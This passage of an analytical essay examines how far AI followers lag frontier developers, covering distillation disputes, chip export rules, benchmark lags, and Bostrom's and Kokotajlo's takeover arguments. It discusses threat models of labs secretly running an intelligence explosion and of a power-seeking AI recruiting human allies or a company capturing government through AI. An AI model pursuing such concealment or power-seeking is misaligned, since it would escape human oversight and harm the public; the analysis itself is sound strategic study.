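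Long tasks are harder to learn by copying, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026). An agent that makes a small mistake at step three of a hundred may end up in a situation its teacher never faced, where the saved examples don't help and its mistakes pile up. It has to practise to learn how to recover. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that most of the compute in this kind of training goes into generating the model's own attempts. Another model's attempts can't replace them. A follower can therefore use distillation to get started quickly in a new subject, but it needs a lot of chips to become very good at it.

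### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers, and use resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional bans. They also say the companies' software switches to another path when an American company blocks one.

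The agencies called distillation "the critical core" of how these companies develop models. They advised American developers to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make those answers less useful for training.

In February, Anthropic had already reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

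China's commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless. A spokesperson said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own "technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

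The ministry is right that distillation goes both ways. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. But Kimi K2.5 is an open model that Thinking Machines could lawfully use this way, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems.

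Chinese developers almost certainly learn from American models, since some describe doing so in their own papers. Chinese military researchers have also done so, according to an earlier Reuters review reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

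Some details of the agencies' account are hard to reconcile with release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either. Later versions of V3 could have used them. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. When a White House adviser made a similar charge in July, a Moonshot employee objected that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Two weeks is too short to train a frontier model, but it might be enough for a last round of fine-tuning. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) quotes the employee, as well as outside experts who saw no evidence for the charge. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data.

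Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together got 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. He considers distillation helpful but not crucial, and in *How distillation is used today* he argues that it is becoming less important as practice on tasks accounts for more of a model's ability. The strongest model is also often not the best one to distill from. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise describes frontier models' answers as a very good starting point for training, but says that losing them probably wouldn't slow Chinese laboratories much.

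US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". Lambert had already rejected this argument in February. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Opus into Sonnet. He thinks a Chinese model could overtake the American models it was distilled from, though this is unlikely.

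American companies have since made distillation harder. In late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was running late because of both tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic and new US limits on chips. The delay therefore doesn't show how much either one matters. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories, because companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

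### Controlling the chips

Lambert expects limits on chips to hold followers back far more than limits on distillation. Getting around an account ban is much easier than smuggling and setting up tens of thousands of chips.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the restrictions.

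Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone in the world who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies, including foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach that limit. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of similar speed to train the model underneath R1, so the limit is low enough to cover projects much smaller than today's frontier runs.

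Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS suspects that chips sent there may end up in China.

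In the same rule, BIS formally repealed most of a January 2025 regulation that it had already said it would not enforce. The repealed parts included an export classification for AI model weights. The US government is therefore tightening control over the chips that a follower needs while giving up a control on model weights.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects this interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. With a twelve-month interval, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That would add about three months to its average lag behind the frontier if new models were still as close to the frontier at release as before, and more if they were also weaker.

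The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* takes a bleak view of the two clampdowns' combined effect. Epoch AI, writing before the rule came out, thought export controls would probably keep the gap between Chinese and American developers from narrowing much for two or three years. After that, the gap depends a lot on how well China learns to make its own advanced chips. The controls could help keep China behind without doing much to hold back Japan, Germany or an American drug company.

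### What the leaders keep to themselves

Most of these routes begin with something the leader has published, sold or announced, but leaders now hold back some of their strongest work. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A competitor can't rent an unreleased model, so it can't distil it. It would have to steal the model, hire people who worked on it, or reach the same result independently.

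On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They haven't said which algorithms are affected, and they are withholding the methods. Even so, other developers now know that there is something to find, much as they did after the news of o1. Since two companies found weaknesses separately, a third with a similarly strong model might too.

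A company might go further and hide an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and within months become better than people at nearly everything. It might do so because its best models are worth more as researchers than as products, or because publicity could make competitors try harder, encourage foreign spies, or lead the government to shut the project down or take it over. The government might also want the project kept secret for national security.

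AI workers would make secrecy much easier than it was for the Manhattan Project. They can't quit or talk to journalists, and a company can record everything they do and erase what they remember. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI workers while the company moves other staff to unrelated projects and uses AI to watch for leaks. From outside, a data centre full of AI researchers looks much like one that serves customers. If an employee did go public, people might dismiss the warning as AI hype.

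There are good objections to this idea. Frontier AI is very expensive to develop, and investors want to see users and revenue. Data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. Foreign intelligence services watch the leading companies closely, and people would have strong reasons to leak a secret this big. Companies may also need customers' feedback to improve their models. And if only one or two companies could do it, governments would know which ones to watch.

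Some of these objections are weaker than they seem. A company could pay for the work by selling older models, and satellite pictures of a data centre don't show what the chips are doing. As AI takes over more of the research, the company would need fewer employees, each of whom might talk. Foreign spying is harder to dismiss, though a foreign government that discovered the secret might keep it too. Complete secrecy for years seems unlikely, but a few months might be enough if progress were fast.

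OpenAI and Anthropic have both published some figures on how AI is speeding up their research, but outsiders still depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

Followers could be taken by surprise even without a deliberate cover-up. Suppose a company's best internal model doubles in ability every six months and the company releases a new model twice a year, so each release is twice as capable as the last. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month and the release schedule stays the same, each release is 64 times as capable as the last. Progress inside the company would still be continuous, but everyone else would see a sudden jump twice a year. Between releases, they would be comparing themselves with a model that the leader had already surpassed.

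## How far behind the followers are

On 3 December 2026, the best AI model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best one on sale. A calendar lag like this is the time since a leader's model first scored at least as well as the follower's model on some test.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

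A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Other major open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95, DeepSeek's R1 130 and Ergo 175.

Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, but Epoch AI has also compared countries. On its general capabilities index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

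Epoch AI also measures the gap in capability. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model averaged 8 points below the best closed one, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace the same gap would have been a lag of sixteen months.

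Epoch AI nevertheless puts the average lag over that period at four months, because its rule favors followers. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts a follower as matching an older model if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. When it requires the follower's main score to be higher, the lag is six months.

### How much depends on the test

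Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Its own coding results put the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on a general index, GLM-5.2 matched a GPT model from 3.4 months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested it, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), as did the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The table combines all these results.

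| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it resembled | Lag at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months at most |
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

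Each short task requires a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. In one of the long simulations, a model has to break into a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

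Followers tend to look better on tests whose questions are public. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) compared V4 Pro with American models on a wider set of tests, some of them secret, and found it about as good as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 97% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 92%. On a secret test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

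To combine its tests, CAISI treats the models like students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each question, such that the chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

On the scale it derives from these abilities, GPT-5.5 was 460 points above V4 Pro when both were new, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance.

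Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models do worse on private tests, and thinks a plausible reason is that their developers work harder to raise public scores. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to lead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

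Lags also differ by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to using any single number because it hides which abilities the followers have matched.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Followers are catching up in hacking, at least by AISI's measure. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, and by July 2026 the lag had fallen to 4 to 7 months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown since July.

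The evidence on general ability is mixed. Epoch AI's figures for early 2026 put followers slightly further behind than its earlier average for January 2023 to October 2025, which was three months and 7 points. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relies on other organisations' data, says the gap narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Raschka's launch figures go up and down with no clear trend.

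News reports often give the gap between Chinese and American models' scores as a percentage, and it has fallen quickly. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported a gap of about 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

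On any test with a maximum score, though, gaps shrink as all the models approach it. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on the competition mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On the secret programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. An average that includes many easy tests will show a small difference even if the leader is far ahead on the hard ones.

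In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between leaders and followers moves in cycles, as one company jumps ahead with a new approach and the others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and choose separate tests for each. In each new era, open-weight models took about half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the era's first closed model. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, but the cycles help explain why other measurements disagree, since the lag looks long soon after a leader has jumped ahead and short just before the next jump.

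### What the lags leave out

These lags are all backward-looking. Suppose a leader makes a discovery in January that its followers will need three years to copy. By March, the measured lag will have grown by only two months, just as it would have if the followers were going to copy the discovery in April.

AISI faced this problem in July 2026, when it warned that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months didn't predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Those jumps were some of the largest it had ever seen. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI judged Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in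 cyberattack ability, study shows*). On Raschka's general index, the same model was only 95 days behind at launch.

Two months later, a follower had matched much of the jump. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, an ability that Anthropic had first announced for Mythos Preview five months earlier. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, and their main complaint was that the model had weak safeguards. They don't say that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. Still, an unusually large jump seems to have taken about as long to copy as earlier ones. Followers could take longer to copy the last step to AGI if it depends on a method that is harder to guess or needs much more compute.

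Most estimates of the lag also leave out the leaders' unreleased models, as Raschka and Epoch AI both point out. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, on 41 real weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available credit, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, which the public could use, and 21% for GLM-5.2. Including Mythos Preview widens the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American model from 20 percentage points to 36.

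Followers have unreleased models too, so the public lag is off by the difference in how long each side waits to release a finished model. If the leader waits five months and the follower waits one, the true lag is four months longer than the public one. If both wait three months, the two lags are the same.

### Why months and not years

In the earlier example, a follower with a fixed budget of $20 million needed 2.8 years to reach the level of a leader that had spent $1 billion. The measured lags are much shorter, partly because companies near the frontier don't have fixed budgets. Z.AI's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025. Investors valued the company at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and at $65 billion by July, so it can raise money for bigger training runs.

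The followers also have more compute relative to the leader than the follower in the example did. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, though it calls this figure speculative. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, about one eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error.

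Even so, six months is surprisingly short. Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with an eleventh of the compute should need a little over a year to catch up. Distillation and published research probably account for some of the difference. Public tests may also overstate Kimi K2.5's abilities, or the estimate for GPT-5 may be too high.

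The published lags are also for whichever follower is doing best at the time. In CAISI's tests, the strongest Chinese model came from Moonshot in November 2025, from DeepSeek in April 2026 and from Z.AI in June. On Raschka's index, Moonshot led again in December. Any one of these companies is usually further behind than the published lag, and a developer that really had only $20 million a year would not appear in the figures.

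Money alone doesn't determine the order, however. Amazon is vastly richer than Moonshot, but its best open-weight model is about three months further behind.

### Who is near the frontier

By the end of May 2026, at least seven companies had a model that scored about as well as GPT-5 or better on Epoch AI's index. The table gives each company's best score, rounded to the nearest point. It also includes xAI, whose Grok 4 was level with OpenAI's o3 when it came out in July 2025.

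| Company | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 152 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150 |
| Z.AI | China | GLM-5.1 | 150 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4 | 147 |

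The differences between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are smaller than the margins of error. The frontier usually advances three points in less than three months, so none of the three had a public model well ahead of the others'.

DeepSeek also belongs on the list because CAISI found V4 Pro about as good as GPT-5, and Amazon joined the list in December with Ergo. That makes ten companies, four Chinese and six American, counting London-based Google DeepMind as American. A less strict standard would add more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier AI in 2025, but a company can write such a plan without having a leading model. The number of Chinese companies on the list will probably grow, since CAISI noted in November 2025 that more and more companies in China were building models as good as the country's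 best.

None of the ten is a government. The closest any state comes in Epoch AI's data may be Falcon-40B, released in 2023 by the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi. It scored 104, below the 126 that GPT-4 had already scored, and was trained with about a ninetieth of GPT-4's compute. Tsinghua University, a Chinese state university, helped develop GLM-4.6, but with a company, Z.AI. These rankings can't rule out a secret government model, because it would not appear in them.

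Governments otherwise rely on companies. CAISI, a US government agency, uses American models through cloud services and runs downloaded copies of the Chinese ones on its own cloud servers. By the definitions at the start, it is a renter of the American models and a holder of the Chinese ones, but it hasn't built any of them.

Only ten companies, in two countries, currently build models near the frontier, far fewer than "every major government and corporation". By comparison, nine countries have nuclear weapons. All ten companies are technology companies, and none is a bank, oil company, car maker or drug company. Some are not major corporations by any usual standard; Z.AI, for example, had less revenue in 2025 than many department stores take in a year.

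Far more organisations are close behind if holding a copy of a model counts. Any bank or ministry with enough chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro and be about three months behind the best public model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from a year earlier or less. Copies can also be cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

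If Chinese companies had not released open weights, a bank that wanted to download the best available model in December would have had to use an American one, which would have left it six months behind instead of three.

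## When a short lead is enough to dominate

Premise 4 is that a short lead does not let the leader dominate. Leads in AI currently last only a few months, but what a leader can do in that time depends on how fast technology is changing. A navy that gets a new kind of warship three months before its rivals gains little if designs change once in a generation, but a great deal if they change every week.

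Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to dominate. Such an advantage is an ability, so a government or company could have it and never use it.

### How long past leads lasted

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The table gives his dates, his rough estimate of the lag between the two superpowers, and the third country to succeed.

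| Technology | First | Second | Lag | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
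| Long-range nuclear missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

The 36 months for the fusion bomb appear to end in 1955, when the Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb. Its 1953 test used a weaker design.

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. Copying used to take far longer. China kept silk-making secret for more than two thousand years and made revealing it punishable by death, and Europeans needed over a thousand years to learn to make porcelain.

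The short lags in the table are all between two superpowers that spied on each other and spent enormous sums to keep up. The third country always succeeded at least five years after the first, and in human spaceflight it took 42 years. In the scenario at the start of this account, four governments and many large companies have an AGI within four years of the first one, which would be faster than any of these six technologies spread.

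Of the six leads, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb came closest to a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had one, or could have got one by building up its arsenal and threatening to destroy any rival programme. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann argued for launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international agency control of nuclear technology. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted.

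The threat might not have worked. The Americans had only a few bombs in the first year. One reader in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* discussion (2014) pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its manufacturing to the German invasion, so losing a few cities might not have stopped it.

For most inventions, a short lead is not enough to dominate. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity. If anyone won that race, it was Thomas Edison, who got rich. But the balance of power between countries stayed the same, and every developed country now has electricity. The essay treats a fast AI takeoff as a possible exception.

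Bostrom explains how a lead of ordinary length could become decisive in AI. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, where the AI starts to do most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A second project follows the same path six months behind. When the first project finishes, the second is three months short of the crossover. The lag is still six months, but one project has a superintelligence and the other has an AI that is somewhat better than a person. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists climbing a hill, who move further apart when the one in front passes the top and speeds up on the way down.

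### Thirty years at a hundred times the speed

Bostrom's example depends on a burst of self-improvement, which people who expect a soft takeoff may not believe in. Kokotajlo did not assume one in his 2019 essay. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

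Kokotajlo began by asking how long a lead countries have needed for conquest. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and he imagined rating countries' ability to make war in the same way. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have been rated at least 400 points above the whole world of thirty years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a squadron of fighter planes could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition.

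No country ever got thirty years ahead of all the others, which in his view is why none of them conquered the world. But if technology advances 10 times as fast, a three-year lead is equivalent to a thirty-year lead at the old pace. At 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, is enough.

He then had to explain how one project could get that far ahead without out-inventing everyone else combined. He used a simple model in which each project can publish or hoard its discoveries, and can always use what others publish. Suppose a hundred projects each make ten discoveries a year. Ninety-nine of them publish everything and one publishes nothing. After three years everyone can use the 2,970 published discoveries, but the hoarder also has 30 of its own, so it leads despite making only 1% of the discoveries.

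Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster along with everything else. People would still work in much the same companies and governments, and the Soviet bomb was an example of how long it can take to use stolen secrets. He also thought a project could go several years without selling anything. At the time, DeepMind's parent company was covering its losses of about a billion dollars a year.

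Britain passed laws to keep the inventions of the early Industrial Revolution in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints, and skilled people got abroad anyway. Kokotajlo thinks this happened because a whole economy leaks secrets much more easily than one AI project, and because Britain would have had to keep its secrets for decades.

In the future Kokotajlo describes, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. Investors or governments fund them generously, and they still use public research but keep their own private. The best project starts a year ahead, but leaks reduce its lead to six months. Kokotajlo says those six months would equal 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. However, he started with a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, which would make six months equal to 5 to 50 years. His figures require a speed-up three times as large.

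### Trade, coalitions and size

In the discussion that followed, Christiano objected, much as Hanson had, that a project which hoards its inventions gives up the income from selling them. Kokotajlo replied that investors could cover the difference for a few years. Others answered that this wouldn't work in an economy growing that fast, because investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year would be comparatively poor the next. Kokotajlo largely accepted this.

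A leader can avoid the problem by selling the use of its AI without revealing how the AI works, as Google has long done with its search engine. In 2026 the leading AI companies earn most of their money this way, so the objection from trade is weaker than it was in 2019, though customers can still learn something by distilling the models they rent. A government could also tax the whole growing economy to fund its own secret project.

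Another objection was that weaker projects would form a coalition and share their research. Kokotajlo thought AI research was hard to share because it depended on a few exceptional people talking face to face. That answer looks weaker now that compute has turned out to be scarcer than insight. He added that a successful coalition would just be another project, so one project would still have a decisive strategic advantage. As he half admitted, this answer is not much use, because if the winning "project" includes most of the world's governments and companies, only the former leader is left for it to dominate.

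The objection about size is harder to answer. Kokotajlo took his figure of thirty years from the largest countries, which were already a sizeable part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. In a note for Grace's reading group, Christiano had similarly estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to out-compete the rest of the world. He thought a jump that large was conceivable but unlikely.

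Budgets have grown since. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute. A project starting at that level would need a 250-fold gain to match Christiano's team, without allowing for growth in the world economy. That is still very large, but the leading companies are now much bigger than the small groups he had in mind.

Kokotajlo replied that size is a poor predictor of who can conquer whom. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred men and a tiny fraction of the country's wealth, and three years later he ruled it. Critics pointed out that many local people fought on the Spanish side and that European diseases killed a large part of the population. Kokotajlo thought the local allies made the comparison stronger, since an AI seeking power could also get people to fight for it.

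His examples of time travel drew criticism too. One reader doubted that the German army of 1939 could have conquered the Europe of 1910, because its tanks would have run out of fuel and local industry couldn't have supplied them. The same reader noted that the United States failed to achieve its political aims in Afghanistan, even though the country's serious weapons dated mostly from the war with the Soviet Union that ended in 1989. Controlling a country evidently takes a different kind of superiority from beating its army.

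Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war with ease. He expected this to happen over shorter and shorter periods if progress sped up. He disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about companies. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company gaining control of the US government with the help of its AI, through lobbying, activism and perhaps some trickery, rather than fighting it.

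### The mistake

Kokotajlo later concluded that his main mistake, which none of these critics had found, was confusing a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. He described it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage.

In the example of the hundred projects, the hoarder has 30 more discoveries than anyone else, and its lead grows by ten every year. But the other 99 projects publish 990 discoveries a year between them, so everyone else needs only about eleven days to match the hoarder's current total. If all the projects become ten times as productive, the other 99 will need only about one day to make 30 discoveries.

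Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90% of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance between them grows only slightly, and the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind.

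The wind represents discoveries that everyone can use. If most of the leader's progress comes from them, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century. The leader would need a strong advantage to make up for this, such as a reputation that attracts the best staff and the most investment, users whose data improves its models, or enough influence to persuade governments to pass rules that keep competitors out.

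Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a project to dominate if it could keep that lead. He guessed that a company doing 30% of all strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably come to dominate. He was puzzled that his new model fitted history so badly, since power had often changed hands quickly and had become more concentrated over time.

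A reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on ideas rather than time. An army with better weapons wins because of the weapons, however recently it got them. Kokotajlo replied that this might be a better way to build the model. The choice makes less difference than it seems if everyone measures leads in the same unit. A convenient unit is the "old year", the amount of progress that used to take a year. Kokotajlo's requirement for conquest is then a capability gap of thirty old years, regardless of the lag in calendar time.

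### When the lag shrinks

Suppose a follower trails the leader by six months of progress at the old pace, and then the leader's progress becomes ten times as fast. The follower's progress might also speed up tenfold, but only six months later, when its own AI reaches the same stage. Or both might speed up on the same day because they use the same new tools.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap if the follower speeds up six months later | Gap if both speed up together |
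|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 old years | 0.5 old years |
| 3 | 2.75 old years | 0.5 old years |
| 6 | 5 old years | 0.5 old years |
| 12 | 5 old years | 0.5 old years |

If the follower speeds up later than the leader, it stays six months behind, and that gap grows to equal five years of progress at the old pace. If both speed up at the same time, the follower needs only 18 days to make what used to be six months of progress, so it is 18 days behind from then on.

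Five years of progress at the old pace is well short of the thirty that Kokotajlo thought necessary. If rivals stayed six months behind, progress would have to be 60 times as fast as before to give the leader a thirty-year lead. The figure is about 51 times for the Chinese models' average lag of seven months, and 120 times for the best open-weight model's lag of three months. But thirty years is only a rough guide, because some years matter much more than others. The American lead in 1945 was about four years, and it included the atomic bomb.

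So premise 4 is safe at the speeds measured so far. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improving AI models had doubled, but that estimate did not cover weapons or industry. If progress were a hundred times faster and followers were still six months behind, the lead would equal fifty years of progress at the old pace, and the premise would probably fail. Whether it holds in a much faster takeoff depends on whether followers speed up when the leader does.

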